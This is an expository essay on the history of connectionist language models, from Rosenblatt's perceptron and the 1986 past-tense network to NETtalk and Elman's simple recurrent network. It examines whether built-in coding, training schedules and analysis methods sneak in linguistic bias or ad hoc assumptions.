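# Explaining connectionist models of language without ad hoc principles or linguistic bias

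## What it would mean to explain a language network without built-in assumptions

Connectionist models of language are neural networks, made of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. They learn from examples of language, and nobody writes the rules of grammar into them. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt began this line of work in 1957 with a device he named the perceptron. In the same year, Noam Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures* and founded a very different approach, generative linguistics. *Generative linguistics and neural networks at 60* (Pater, 2018) starts from this coincidence. The two schools developed separately for about thirty years, until David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network in 1986 to turn English verbs into their past tenses. This started a dispute that was never clearly settled. Looking back after twenty-five years, Seidenberg and Plaut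 (2012) could not say who had won, though they found that the network ideas had spread through much of the study of language. Today's large language models belong to the same broad family.

Part of the quarrel concerns explanation. When a network handles language well, researchers want to say how it does so, and their answers tend to use the vocabulary of linguistics: nouns, subjects, phrases. Perhaps the network arrived at something like those categories through learning. Or perhaps a person put them there, in the design, in the training text or in the act of looking. (Whether a network that reproduces a behaviour thereby explains it is a separate dispute, which a network for reading aloud later provoked.)

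### How the networks work

Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection between units has a weight, which may be positive or negative. The net input to unit *j* is the sum, over all sending units *i*, of *a*ᵢ × *w*ᵢⱼ, where *a*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit *j*. Whether unit *j* switches on depends on how this sum compares with a threshold.

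Pater gives a small example of a unit with two inputs. The first is 1 if an object is black and 0 if it is white, and the second is 1 if the object is a star and 0 otherwise. The weights are 0.75 and 0.34, and the threshold is 0.5. A black star produces 0.75 + 0.34 = 1.09 and a black diamond produces 0.75, so the unit switches on for both. A white star produces only 0.34, so the unit stays off. The unit therefore picks out black objects, although it consists of two weights and a threshold and contains no statement about blackness.

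A network learns by changing its weights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a standard method called the delta rule, in which the change in a weight equals a small learning rate times the difference between the desired and actual output, times the activation of the sending unit. If the task for Pater's unit changes from picking out black things to picking out stars, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a fixed threshold, two weights need correcting. The white star should switch the unit on but doesn't, so the star weight rises by 0.1 at each correction and reaches 0.54 after two. The black weight falls because the black diamond wrongly switches the unit on, and after three corrections it is 0.45. The unit now picks out stars. Rosenblatt proved that this kind of procedure always finds suitable weights if they exist.

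No pair of weights will make a single unit respond to things that are black or star-shaped but not both. Adding a layer of hidden units between input and output solves this. In Pater's version, one hidden unit switches on only for a black star, because its weights of 0.26 and 0.27 exceed the threshold only when added together. A second hidden unit switches on for anything that is black or a star. The first unit passes −0.3 to the output and the second passes 0.6, so a white star yields 0.6, which is enough to switch the output on, while a black star yields only 0.3, which is not.

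Hidden units are hard to train because the training data don't specify what their activations should be. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularized one solution, backpropagation. This method sends the output error backwards through the connections, assigns each hidden unit a share of the error in proportion to its outgoing weights, and adjusts its incoming weights accordingly. The network's hidden state is the list of all its hidden units' activations at one moment.

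In the simplest scheme for representing things in a network, each unit stands for one thing, and the designer can label it. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes the alternative, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. This allows the network to generalise. If it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weights attached to the chimpanzee pattern change, and because the gorilla pattern shares many of the same units, the network's response to gorillas changes too. But the network is also harder to interpret. No single unit stands for chimpanzees, so anyone who wants to know what the network has learned about apes must analyse the patterns.

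Most of the language networks in the cases ahead learn by predicting the next word. Given "woman" from the sentence "woman smash plate", the network should produce "smash". The text supplies the correct answer, so no one needs to annotate it with parts of speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* points out that exact prediction is usually impossible. A fairer test is whether the network activates the words that could grammatically come next and leaves the rest inactive. To do this, the network needs some memory of the earlier words. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman provided that memory in his simple recurrent network, which receives a copy of its own previous hidden state along with each new word.

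### Rules, and the promise of doing without them

In 1957 Chomsky described a grammar as a device that generates all the grammatical sentences of a language and no ungrammatical ones. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, called the psychological version of this idea the "explicit inaccessible rule" view. On this view, the mind stores rules as propositions in a subsystem that speakers cannot inspect. Children learn the rules by guessing and discarding bad guesses, and inborn knowledge of possible human languages limits which guesses they consider. Rumelhart and McClelland opposed this view and acknowledged that their description of it was "perhaps extreme".

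On the rule view, as McClelland and Patterson describe it, the English past-tense rule applies to anything identified as a verb stem, whatever its sound, meaning or frequency. A mind that uses the rule must therefore already have the category "verb stem". It must also keep *went* and *came* in a separate list of exceptions.

Connectionists saw an opportunity in explaining the exceptions. Plunkett (1988), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, introduced the new models to psychologists and listed their attractions. One was that they tended to account for the details of behaviour "within a single framework that does not require ad hoc assumptions" to deal with apparent exceptions. The same weights that turn *walk* into *walked* would also turn *come* into *came*, with no second mechanism. He added that the network would organise itself with "a minimum amount of pre-wiring". Rumelhart and McClelland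 illustrated the general idea with a honeycomb, an example they owed to the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular structure, but that structure comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, not from a rule stored in the wax.

Plunkett claimed less than later readers might suppose. He described a tendency, tied it to exceptional behaviour, and allowed for a minimum of pre-wiring. Later in the same article he remarked that no self-respecting cognitive scientist believed the newborn mind was a blank slate. He also co-authored *Rethinking innateness* (Elman, Bates, Johnson and colleagues, 1996), which states that "all connectionist models have prior constraints of one sort or another".

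### Two complaints that are easy to confuse

Critics of a network explanation tend to accuse it of either linguistic bias or relying on an ad hoc organising principle. Linguistic bias means building a category or structure from linguistics, such as noun, subject or phoneme, into the model or its analysis beforehand. An ad hoc organising principle is a constraint that someone adds to get the result, with no independent reason for it.

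Philosophers disagree about what makes an assumption ad hoc. On one prominent account, it is ad hoc if it lacks independent empirical support. Schindler criticises that account in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* and argues that the problem is a lack of coherence. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning*, a paper from the debate over connectionism, combines both ideas. On its definition, an assumption is ad hoc if it is made only to fit the data at hand, cannot be tested separately from the whole theory, and is unconnected to the theory's core principles. In the paper's example, a theory of how people learn to pair words with shapes must assume that they can represent words and shapes. That assumption is not ad hoc, because people also recognise words and shapes when no pairing is involved, and an experimenter can test this separately.

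A principle with independent support is not ad hoc, even if the model would fail without it. Suppose a network learns nothing until its designer halves the number of hidden units. This change is ad hoc if the designer's only reason for it is that the network then works, but not if measurements of children's memory had already given a reason to use a small hidden layer.

A modeling choice can be linguistically biased without being ad hoc, and vice versa. Giving a model an inventory of phonemes introduces linguistic bias, but decades of phonetics research may support that inventory. Tuning a learning rate until a curve has the right shape is ad hoc, even though it involves no linguistics.

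Some critics think Plunkett's promise failed on a matter much larger than irregular verbs. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and a theory of the mind ought to explain why such abilities come in pairs. *Categorial Compositionality* argues that some networks produce this pairing and others do not, and that connectionism can single out the ones that do only by an ad hoc assumption. It makes the same complaint about the rule view. The paper proposes a third theory, based on category theory, so its criticism of the other two is not disinterested. It is still fair to ask of any model whether a slightly different network, equally consistent with the theory, would have behaved differently.

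### Where an assumption can get in

Built-in assumptions can enter through the coding of inputs and outputs, the architecture, the training data and their order, the method of analysis, and the labels given to the results.

The choice of input coding can remove the need for a hidden layer. In Pater's example of classifying shapes, a single layer of weights can capture "black or a star but not both" if the network has a third input that is 1 only for black stars and has a strongly negative weight. The designer has then solved the problem in the coding, before any learning takes place. Rumelhart and colleagues write that when a network has no hidden units, "the coding provided by the external world must suffice". The 1986 past-tense network had no hidden units, and its designers had devised an elaborate code for the sounds of verbs.

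Architecture covers the number of layers, the arrangement of connections, the activation function and the learning rule. Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*, ranks constraints on a network from the most specific to the most diffuse. The most specific is setting the weights by hand before learning starts. *Rethinking innateness* treats the equivalent in brains as the only mechanism that could hold detailed inborn knowledge of grammar. The choice of layers or learning rule constrains a network far less directly, but it still matters. For example, a recurrent connection encodes nothing about nouns, but a network that reads one word at a time cannot register word order without one.

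Training data also carry assumptions. In some early experiments, the researcher wrote a small grammar and had a computer generate sentences from it, so the data were built from categories such as noun and verb before training began. Training on ordinary text avoids this, but the order in which the data are presented also matters. Elman (1993) reported that networks did better when their early experience covered only a restricted range of the data, which he called "the importance of starting small". He also cited work on other problems where a network given only a subset of the data gets stuck on a wrong generalisation and needs the whole set from the beginning. A training schedule that helps one model may harm another, so an ad hoc principle can easily enter unnoticed through the choice of schedule.

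Every method of interpreting a trained network looks for a certain kind of structure. Hierarchical clustering, which groups hidden states by similarity, produces a tree from any set of numbers, including random ones. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from hidden states, can test only for that property. One precaution is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights and see how much of the result remains.

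The last step is naming what the hidden units represent. Plunkett describes a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned family relationships, in which the hidden units came to represent gender and generation. These are good names, and people already had them. He also mentions that hidden units sometimes divide up a problem in ways that are not obvious to humans, and that one network found a novel solution to the either-but-not-both problem. Such findings are presumably harder to publish and certainly harder to name, so the published record may exaggerate how closely networks' representations match linguists' categories.

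The next nine cases run from the past-tense network to the causal experiments of 2025 and 2026. In each case, readers can ask who supplied the assumption at each of these five places and on what grounds.

### Three demands under one slogan

"Without built-in assumptions" can mean that the model contains no linguistic categories, that the analysis contains none, or that there are no assumptions of any kind. People on both sides of the debate shift between these meanings.

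Every learner has to make some assumptions. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than consistency with the examples (quoted by Gordon and desJardins). Endless generalisations fit any finite set of examples, so a learner that settles on one has a bias in this sense, usually called an inductive bias, whether or not its designer intended it.

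Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) put the point in statistical terms in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. When a learner is trained on many different samples, the average squared difference between its answers and the truth splits into two parts. One is the squared gap between the learner's average answer and the truth, which is large when the learner assumes the wrong kind of pattern. The other is variance, the scatter of its answers around their average, which is large when the learner depends too heavily on the particular examples it received. Removing assumptions tends to reduce the first part and increase the second, and then only more data will help. Geman and colleagues concluded that learning complex tasks is "essentially impossible" without carefully designed biases in the architecture. Training sets have since grown far beyond anything they had in mind, which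 weakens the practical warning a good deal, but Mitchell's logical point holds for any amount of text.

Keeping linguistic categories out of the model is much more achievable. A next-word network comes close if its words have arbitrary codes and its training data is plain text. The fact that it has layers and a learning rule does not show that anyone built in a grammar. *Rethinking innateness* stresses this distinction between mechanism and content, arguing that a mechanism that is not specific to language may produce results that are. But researchers can still introduce linguistic categories when they analyze the model. If a researcher sorts the hidden states into nouns and verbs, the division could have come from either the network or the sorting, even though nobody gave the network those labels.

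The analysis may not have to avoid linguistics. Describing a honeycomb as hexagonal brings in a concept from geometry, and the description is still true. Rumelhart and McClelland accepted rules as descriptions and thought they fitted human performance fairly closely. Linguistic terms become a problem when the analysis would have produced them from almost any network, or when a reader mistakes the description for the network's mechanism.

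Plunkett's promise differs from all three demands. It allows a model to contain many assumptions, some of them linguistic, as long as each has support independent of the result it helped to produce. This standard is easier to meet than the slogan's, and a critic can check it one assumption at a time.

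## The past-tense network of 1986 and the sound coding it was given

The network that started the dispute took the sound of an English verb stem and produced the sound of its past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted it to go through the same three stages as children. Children first use a few common past tenses, such as *came* and *went*, correctly. Later they add *-ed* to new verbs, but also to verbs they used to get right, and say *comed* or even *camed*. The correct irregular forms then return over several years. Accuracy on irregular verbs therefore follows a U-shaped curve with age, and many psychologists took the dip as a sign that the child had discovered a rule.

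Because the network had no hidden units, much of the argument about it became an argument about its input code.

### Turning *came* into numbers

A word is a sequence of sounds, but a layer of units has no order. Rumelhart and McClelland borrowed Wickelgren's 1969 solution of breaking the word into overlapping triples of sounds. With # for the edge of a word and *ay* for the vowel, *came* becomes #-k-ay, k-ay-m and ay-m-#. Because they overlap, the triples usually fit together in only one way, so an unordered set of them still preserves the order of the sounds.

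Giving each triple its own unit would have been impractical. The 35 sounds in the scheme make 42,875 triples, even without counting word edges, and linking every input unit to every output unit would take about two billion weights. It would also have blocked generalisation, because the unit for k-ay-m would have nothing in common with the unit for g-ay-m. So the designers described each sound by its value on four dimensions.

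| Sound | Type | Subtype | Place in the mouth | Voicing or length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | interrupted | stop | back | unvoiced |
| ay | vowel | low | front | long |
| m | interrupted | nasal | front | voiced |

Each unit in the network, called a Wickelfeature, stands for one property of each of three consecutive sounds. In the middle triple of *came*, k and m provide four pairs of properties: interrupted and interrupted, stop and nasal, back and front, unvoiced and voiced. Each pair combines with each of the vowel's four properties, which gives 16 units. One of these stands for an unvoiced sound, then a long one, then a voiced one. At the start of the word, the edge combines with each property of k and each property of the vowel to give another 16, and the end of the word gives 16 more. These groups cannot overlap, so *came* switches on 48 units.

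To save space, the designers dropped every unit whose two outer properties came from different dimensions. The dimensions have 3, 2, 3 and 2 values, leaving 9 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 26 possible outer pairs. Combining these with the 10 possible middle properties gives 260 units. Another 100 units cover the starts of words and 100 more cover the ends, for a total of 460.

Rumelhart and McClelland called the last step blurring. Along with each of these units, they switched on most of the units that had the same middle property and the same property on one side but a different one on the other. Each of these similar units had a 0.9 probability of being included, and the selection for a given triple stayed the same throughout.

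### One layer of weights and a decoder

The network had 460 input units for the stem and 460 output units for the past tense, with a weight from every input to every output. That makes 211,600 weights, all starting at zero. An output unit switched on with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T)),

where net is the unit's net input, θ is its threshold and T, the "temperature", controls how random the response is. Learning followed Rosenblatt's procedure, with a learning rate of 1, and changed the thresholds as well as the weights.

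Rumelhart and McClelland set T at 200. They mention that randomness also slows learning, so that the regular verbs disturb the irregular ones "over a much longer period of time". The length of the dip therefore depends partly on the value chosen for T.

The active output units almost never corresponded to exactly one word. A separate decoder, which did not learn, made candidate words compete to account for the active units. For most of their measurements, Rumelhart and McClelland supplied the candidates. For *give* these were *gave*, *give*, *gived* and *gaved*. They let the decoder choose freely among strings of sounds only when testing new verbs. Decoding 86 verbs took about 28 hours of computer time, and they estimated that doing the same throughout training would have taken more than three years.

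### Ten verbs, then 420

The full set contained 506 verbs, sorted by frequency. The network first went through the ten most common verbs ten times. Eight of them were irregular. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 of them regular, and the network went through all 420 verbs 190 times. They kept the remaining 86 verbs for testing.

A miniature network in the same chapter shows why this schedule produces a dip. It has eight inputs and eight outputs. Every input pattern contains one unit from 1–3, one from 4–6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output repeats the first two and swaps 7 for 8 or 8 for 7, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The one exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. When the network trained on just these two examples, it got each output unit right nearly 90 per cent of the time. With one example of each kind, the training did not yet favour either as the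 rule. Rumelhart and McClelland then presented all 18 possible patterns, 17 of them regular. After ten rounds the network was swapping the 7 in the exception too. After 40 rounds it still got that part wrong more than half the time, but after 500 it was nearly always right. Each regular example had pushed the shared weights in the same direction, and the network could relearn the exception only once the regular patterns produced few errors.

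The verb network behaved in much the same way. It did well on the ten common verbs until the other 410 were added in round 11. From then until about round 30, the regularised forms of the common irregular verbs were stronger than the correct ones. The correct forms then slowly became stronger again, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

On the 86 unfamiliar verbs, the network produced over 90 per cent of the output features correctly, and almost 85 per cent for the irregular ones. It did less well on whole words. For 48 of the 72 new regular verbs, the correct past tense was the only response above the designers' threshold of 0.2. For another 12, the network produced the correct form along with one or two competing forms, and for six, including *jump* and *warm*, it produced nothing above threshold. It also produced *wept* for *weep* and *clung* for *cling*,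 although *clinged* was a competitor. Having trained on pairs like *sleep* and *slept*, it turned *sip* into *sept*. Some outputs were much stranger, such as *squawked* for *squat*, *toureder* for *tour* and *membled* for *mail*.

Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that people would be unlikely to make those last errors. They also noted that the young children in Jean Berko's 1958 study gave invented verbs regular past tenses only 51 per cent of the time. Since children don't apply the rule perfectly either, this is a fair reply about the error rate, but it doesn't explain errors like *membled*.

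### The representations it crucially supposes

Two long critiques appeared in the same volume of the journal *Cognition*. One of them, *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning* (Lachter and Bever, 1988), argued that some connectionist models had rule-based linguistic representations built in and that others used arbitrary devices to mimic the effects of rules. Lachter and Bever called such devices TRICS, for "the representations it crucially supposes". Their criticism covered both linguistic bias and ad hoc principles. Their main examples from the past-tense model were the choice of sound features, the treatment of word boundaries and the blurring.

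The features in the code supply much of what the network needs to learn the regular past tense. The regular English ending is pronounced *t* after unvoiced sounds, as in *walked*, and *d* after voiced ones, as in *jogged*, with an extra vowel when the verb itself ends in *t* or *d*. The code contains a unit for "vowel, then unvoiced sound, then end of word", which *walk*, *map* and *pass* all switch on. The network still had to learn which ending goes with that unit, but it did not have to learn that these final sounds belong together. Rumelhart and McClelland wrote that they wanted a code that would give the network "a natural basis for generalizations" about how present and past forms correspond.

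This is linguistic bias, but it is hard to call ad hoc. The other critique, Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism*, gives an independent reason for including voicing, using an example from the linguist Morris Halle. English speakers who pronounce the end of *Bach* in the German way know that the past tense of a verb *to Bach* would end in *t*, although no English word has that final sound. They have no stored examples to copy, so they must be generalising over voicing.

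Word boundaries are a more debatable case. Of the 460 units, 200 include the edge of a word, and the designers kept all of these when they removed most combinations inside words. The network therefore had a very detailed record of the last two sounds of every verb, which is where English marks the past tense. However, the 200 units are split equally between the start and end of the word, and the English past tense adds nothing at the start. Designers tuning the code to produce a suffix would have had little reason to include those 100 units.

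Blurring, the strongest example, varied the properties of the neighbouring sounds but always kept the property of the middle one. According to Pinker and Prince, Lachter and Bever showed that this partly recreates the single phoneme as a unit, in a model that was supposed to work with triples. No principle of connectionist theory requires blurring the outer sounds but not the middle one. Rumelhart and McClelland justified the 0.9 probability by reporting that it gave fast generalisation while keeping the verbs distinct enough. A setting chosen because it makes the model perform well is ad hoc in the sense defined earlier, unless someone can find another reason for it.

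None of this puts the past-tense rule itself into the input. With the same units, the network could also have learned a language that marked the past with *b*, or at the front of the verb. Shuffling the features among the sounds and retraining the network would have measured more directly how much the features contributed. The 1986 chapter reports no such comparison.

### A bad code for sounds

Lachter and Bever objected to the code because it contained linguistics, while Pinker and Prince, a psychologist and a linguist, thought the linguistics in it was bad.

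Their simplest objection is that some pairs of words have the same code. In the Australian language Oykangand, *albal* means "straight" and *albalbal* means "ramrod straight". Both contain the triples #al, alb, lba, bal and al#, and the code records only which triples occur, so it is identical for the two words. English has few such cases, and Rumelhart and McClelland claimed only that the code was sufficient for the past tenses of about 500 common English verbs. But they also meant it to illustrate a general way of representing words, and the problem arises even with a word like *albalbal*, which is not especially long.

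The code also fails to capture which words sound alike. *Slit* and *silt* share no triples, although one could easily change into the other, as *brid* became *bird* and *thrid* became *third* in English. Converting the triples to features helps only a little, because *brid* is still as close to *blud* as it is to *bird*.

Pinker and Prince's most interesting complaint is that the network could easily learn a rule that no human language has, which is to form the past tense by reversing the verb, so that the past of *pit* is *tip*. By connecting each unit to its mirror image, the network could learn this as easily as it could learn to leave verbs unchanged. Pinker and Prince count this against the model as a theory of people, who presumably can't learn such a rule so readily. It also limits Lachter and Bever's charge, because a code that makes reversal easy builds in some phonetics but very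 little about what human grammars are like.

Other objections concern information that the network never received. *Ring* and *wring* sound the same, so they had the same code, and the network could not produce *rang* for one and *wrung* for the other. The network also had no access to the rest of English, where the pattern behind the past tense's *t* and *d* recurs. Words formed from nouns, such as *hooked* and *horned*, take *t* or *d* in the same way. Plurals, possessives and the shortened forms of *is* and *has* take *s* or *z* on the same grounds. Pinker and Prince counted about eleven places where the pattern occurs. If each had a separate network, the pattern would have to be learned eleven times, and nothing would explain why every network learned the same one.

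They were also unimpressed by the dip. Regular verbs made up 20 per cent of the network's vocabulary in the first ten rounds and 80 per cent from the eleventh. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that this exaggerated any change in a child's experience, and defended it by pointing to the rapid growth of young children's vocabularies. For their explanation to work, however, the proportion of regular verbs has to jump at about the time when the errors begin. Later counts of children's and parents' recorded speech found no support for a link between the errors and the number or proportion of regular verbs. (Staged training would return with Elman's grammar network, in a different role.)

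Pinker and Prince blamed the odd outputs on the kind of network. A network that associates patterns of sound is good at finding families of similar verbs, such as *sing* and *ring*. Such families do exist among irregular verbs, which Pinker and Prince took to be largely a matter of memory. But they saw the regular ending as a default that applies to any verb without an irregular form, however it sounds, so they thought a network that relies on similarity was the wrong tool for producing it.

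### Was the coding to blame?

In 1988, D. M. Egedi and R. W. Sproat of AT&T Bell Laboratories tried replacing the Wickelfeatures, which might have caused the original network's trouble. Their network, described in *Pinker & Prince Reply (short version)* (Pinker and Prince, 1988), coded each sound by its position in the word, had three layers instead of two, learned by backpropagation and used a completely different decoder. Its successes and failures were "virtually identical" to those of the original. Pinker and Prince saw this as confirming a prediction that the fault lay in trying to learn the regular rule by associating sound patterns, whatever the coding.

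The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, whose questions they were answering on a mailing list, was not persuaded. He thought that a statistical learner could surely discover that one ending works in most cases, and that two failed networks did not prove otherwise. He thought the code might still lack something, or the network might also need to learn plurals and other forms. He described himself as a sceptic about what connectionism had achieved, so he had no obvious stake in defending the model.

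In the same exchange Pinker and Prince proposed a useful test for built-in rules. Some network can certainly learn the past tense, they said, because a designer could wire one to do exactly what a rule does. But if the designer chose that wiring "because the regular rule is a default", then the explanation comes from the rule theory, and the network is just one way to implement it. The test depends on where the designer's reasons came from, so it is hard to apply when the designer has simply tried several settings and kept the best.

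Connectionists mostly replied with better models. MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, answered both critiques with a new network that used backpropagation, a larger set of verbs and a new sound code. They argued, as their title suggests, that the faults of one program need not be faults of the idea behind it. Their code replaced the triples with a template of consonant and vowel slots, but consonants and vowels are also linguistic categories. Models of reading aloud changed their input coding in a similar way.

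The vocabulary jump was easier to remove. In *Connectionism and the mind*, Bechtel (2002) follows his discussion of the U-shaped curve with simulations by Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman. Their networks had a hidden layer and learned artificial verbs that copied the main English patterns. The dip in the 1986 network depended on a sudden change in its training vocabulary, but in these networks individual verbs could go from right to wrong and back again without one, because the different patterns competed for the same weights.

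Meanwhile the argument moved towards data from people. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson set out three predictions of the rule account: the regular ending should apply uniformly to all verbs, it should appear suddenly in children's speech, and brain damage should be able to impair it separately. A connectionist account predicts the opposite on all three points, and none of these predictions depends on Wickelfeatures.

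### Sounds one at a time

A recurrent network can take in the sounds of a word in order, which removes the need for triples. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the problem with such a model in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*. One part of the model takes in the stem one sound at a time and builds up a hidden state, which another part uses to produce the past tense one sound at a time. Each sound is represented by its own list of numbers, which training adjusts, so no one has to label it as voiced or nasal. Kirov and Cotterell concluded that this kind of network overcomes most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms without simplifying the task.

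The designers still had to supply an inventory of phonemes, so some linguistic bias remains, but far less than in 1986. The network also seems not to have needed the hand-made features to perform well on real verbs. This result answers the engineering part of Lachter and Bever's complaint better than any argument about the old model could.

It is less clear whether the new network, which has fewer built-in assumptions about sound, behaves like a person. In *Are we there yet?* (2019), Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater tested it on invented verbs and compared its answers with people's. The match varied from one training run to the next, although only the random starting weights had changed. When they pooled the runs, an older rule-based model fitted the human answers better than the network did.

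Large language models complicate this further because nobody trains them on pairs of stems and past tenses. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Valentin Hofmann, Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, but adjectives in *-ous* and *-ive* vary. The researchers fitted two learners to GPT-J's own training text, one based on rules and an analogical one that compares each new word with stored examples. The two predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for the regular endings, but the analogical learner did much better for the variable ones. GPT-J was also sensitive to the frequency of individual words, even with regular endings, which would not be expected from a simple rule.

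That result is closer to Rumelhart and McClelland's account than to Pinker and Prince's. However, GPT-J dates from 2021 and is small by current standards, so the result may not hold for today's leading models. The comparison is still a good one, because regular cases alone could not have distinguished the two accounts.

### Tokens as a coding assumption

Language models usually receive text as numbered pieces, called tokens, rather than as letters or sounds. A program called a tokenizer divides the text into these pieces and gives each its number. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes. It finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. This leaves frequent words as single tokens and splits rare and invented words into several.

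Coding words as tokens has something in common with the bare triples that Rumelhart and McClelland rejected. If *sing* and *sang* are both whole tokens, their numbers are no more alike than those of *sing* and *table*, so the model has to learn from text that the two words are related. A tokenizer can also split words in misleading ways. It might divide an invented verb like *spling* into *spl* and *ing*, although the *ing* here is not the ending found in *walking*. Testing a model on invented words therefore also tests how the tokenizer divides them.

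However, Rumelhart and McClelland chose their features with the past tense in mind, whereas byte-pair encoding follows frequency, and nobody adjusts it to make a model inflect verbs correctly. Linguistic knowledge enters mainly through the way text is prepared before encoding. When OpenAI built GPT-2 in 2019, its researchers noticed that the method was wasting tokens on variants such as *dog.*, *dog!* and *dog?*, and stopped it from merging letters with punctuation. The pattern they wrote for dividing text also separates the English endings *'s*, *'re*, *'ve* and *'ll*, which puts a small piece of English grammar into the input code. But they blocked the merges for efficiency, not to explain how the model inflects verbs, so the charge of being ad hoc doesn't really apply.

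Some newer models work on single bytes instead of using a tokenizer, but their input is still spelling, which already contains some analysis of words. Pinker and Prince point out that English uses the same letter *i* in *bite* and *bit* although the vowels are different. Spelling therefore gives a model trained on letters a connection between the two forms that the network of 1986 had to learn from sound.

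## Word classes found in hidden units, and the same classes found in plain text statistics

NETtalk, the network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) presented in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, also started from spelling. It learned to read English aloud, taking in seven letters at a time and producing the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Backpropagation adjusted 18,629 weights, including each unit's threshold.

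A version without hidden units levelled off at 82 per cent of sounds correct on the 1,000 most common English words, while a version with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent. With no further training, the larger network then got 77 per cent of sounds right across a dictionary of 20,012 words.

Although Sejnowski and Rosenberg inspected the hidden units one at a time to find out what they represented, they learned little this way. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once, and about a fifth of the units were strongly active for any given letter. So the researchers compared patterns of activation across all the hidden units.

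### How a cluster analysis builds its tree

Sejnowski and Rosenberg took a network with 80 hidden units that had learned the 1,000 words to 95 per cent accuracy and sorted its hidden states by letter and sound. This gave 79 sets, with *c* pronounced *k* in one and *c* pronounced *s* in another. They averaged the activations within each set to get 79 lists of 80 numbers, then measured the Euclidean distance between every two lists. They merged the two closest lists into a group and kept merging the next closest pair, whether two lists, two groups or one of each, until everything had joined a single tree.

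The last merge, at the top of the tree, joined all the vowels to all the consonants. Below that, the vowels grouped mainly by letter and the consonants more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees differed only in some details.

The analyst makes several decisions before a program does the merging. Sorting by letter and sound and then averaging removes other information, so the tree cannot show, for instance, whether the network treats the beginnings and ends of words differently. The analyst also chooses a distance measure and a rule for the distance between groups. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used complete linkage, which takes the distance between the two groups' farthest members. A rule that takes the nearest members can produce a different tree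 from the same numbers. After the merging, someone has to read the members of each branch and name it.

In NETtalk, too, the output code already separated vowels from consonants before training. Like the designers of the past-tense network, Sejnowski and Rosenberg described sounds by features such as voicing and position in the mouth. Apart from a few borderline symbols, every vowel used at least one of three units for height (high, medium or low), and no consonant used any of them. A network trained to produce such different outputs for vowels and consonants would be expected to separate them in its hidden layer. Sejnowski and Rosenberg acknowledged that they had chosen the input and output codes, and correctly pointed out that these contained nothing specific to English, but the vowel-consonant distinction at the top of their tree isn't specific to English either. The grouping of vowels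 by letter is better evidence of something the network learned in training, because the output code contains no letters.

### Nouns and verbs from predicting the next word

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) describes a network whose word classes were not coded in its input. Elman trained this simple recurrent network to predict the next word of a text. Each of the 29 words in its vocabulary had its own input unit, so *cat* was no more similar to *dog* than to *smash*. The network had 31 input units (two were spare), 31 output units, 150 hidden units and another 150 units to hold a copy of the previous hidden state. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words each. Elman joined them into a stream of 27,354 words, with no sentence boundaries marked, and the network went through the stream six times.

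The network's error against the actual next word was 0.88, compared with 1.0 for a network that left every output off. Since exact prediction was impossible, Elman calculated from the text how often each possible word followed a given beginning of a sentence, and compared the outputs with those frequencies. Against the frequencies, the error was 0.053, and the average cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions, was 0.916.

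Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through the network again, averaged the hidden states for each word and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree separated verbs from nouns. The nouns split into animates and inanimates, the animates into humans and animals, and the inanimates into food, breakable things and a remainder that included *car* and *rock*. The verbs split by whether they always, sometimes or never took an object.

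Elman had written these classes into the program that generated the text. The program had about a dozen classes, such as human nouns, fragile nouns and verbs of destruction, and a list of templates for combining them. One template put a human noun before a verb of destruction and a fragile noun, which gives "woman smash plate". In the tree, *monster*, *lion* and *dragon* formed a branch that Elman called large animals. Aggressive creatures were the only animals that the templates allowed to smash things and eat people. Hill (2024), in *Why transformers are obviously good models of language*, says that Elman's clusters emerged from patterns built into his synthetic input, and also that the network inferred the classes. Both descriptions are fair, because the network received no labels and had to recover Elman's classes from word order.

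Tony Plate pointed out to Elman a problem with averaging the hidden states for each word. A hidden state depends on both the current word and the preceding ones, and words of the same class tend to follow the same kinds of words, so their averages will be similar even if the network has learned nothing. Elman then clustered the hidden states for every individual occurrence and found that no occurrence of one word landed in another word's branch. This shows that the words stayed distinct, but not that the larger classes required learning. A network with random weights might well pass the same check, since each word's own input unit pushes the hidden state in its own direction. It would have been more informative to run the whole analysis on an untrained network, a control that later became common in work with probes.

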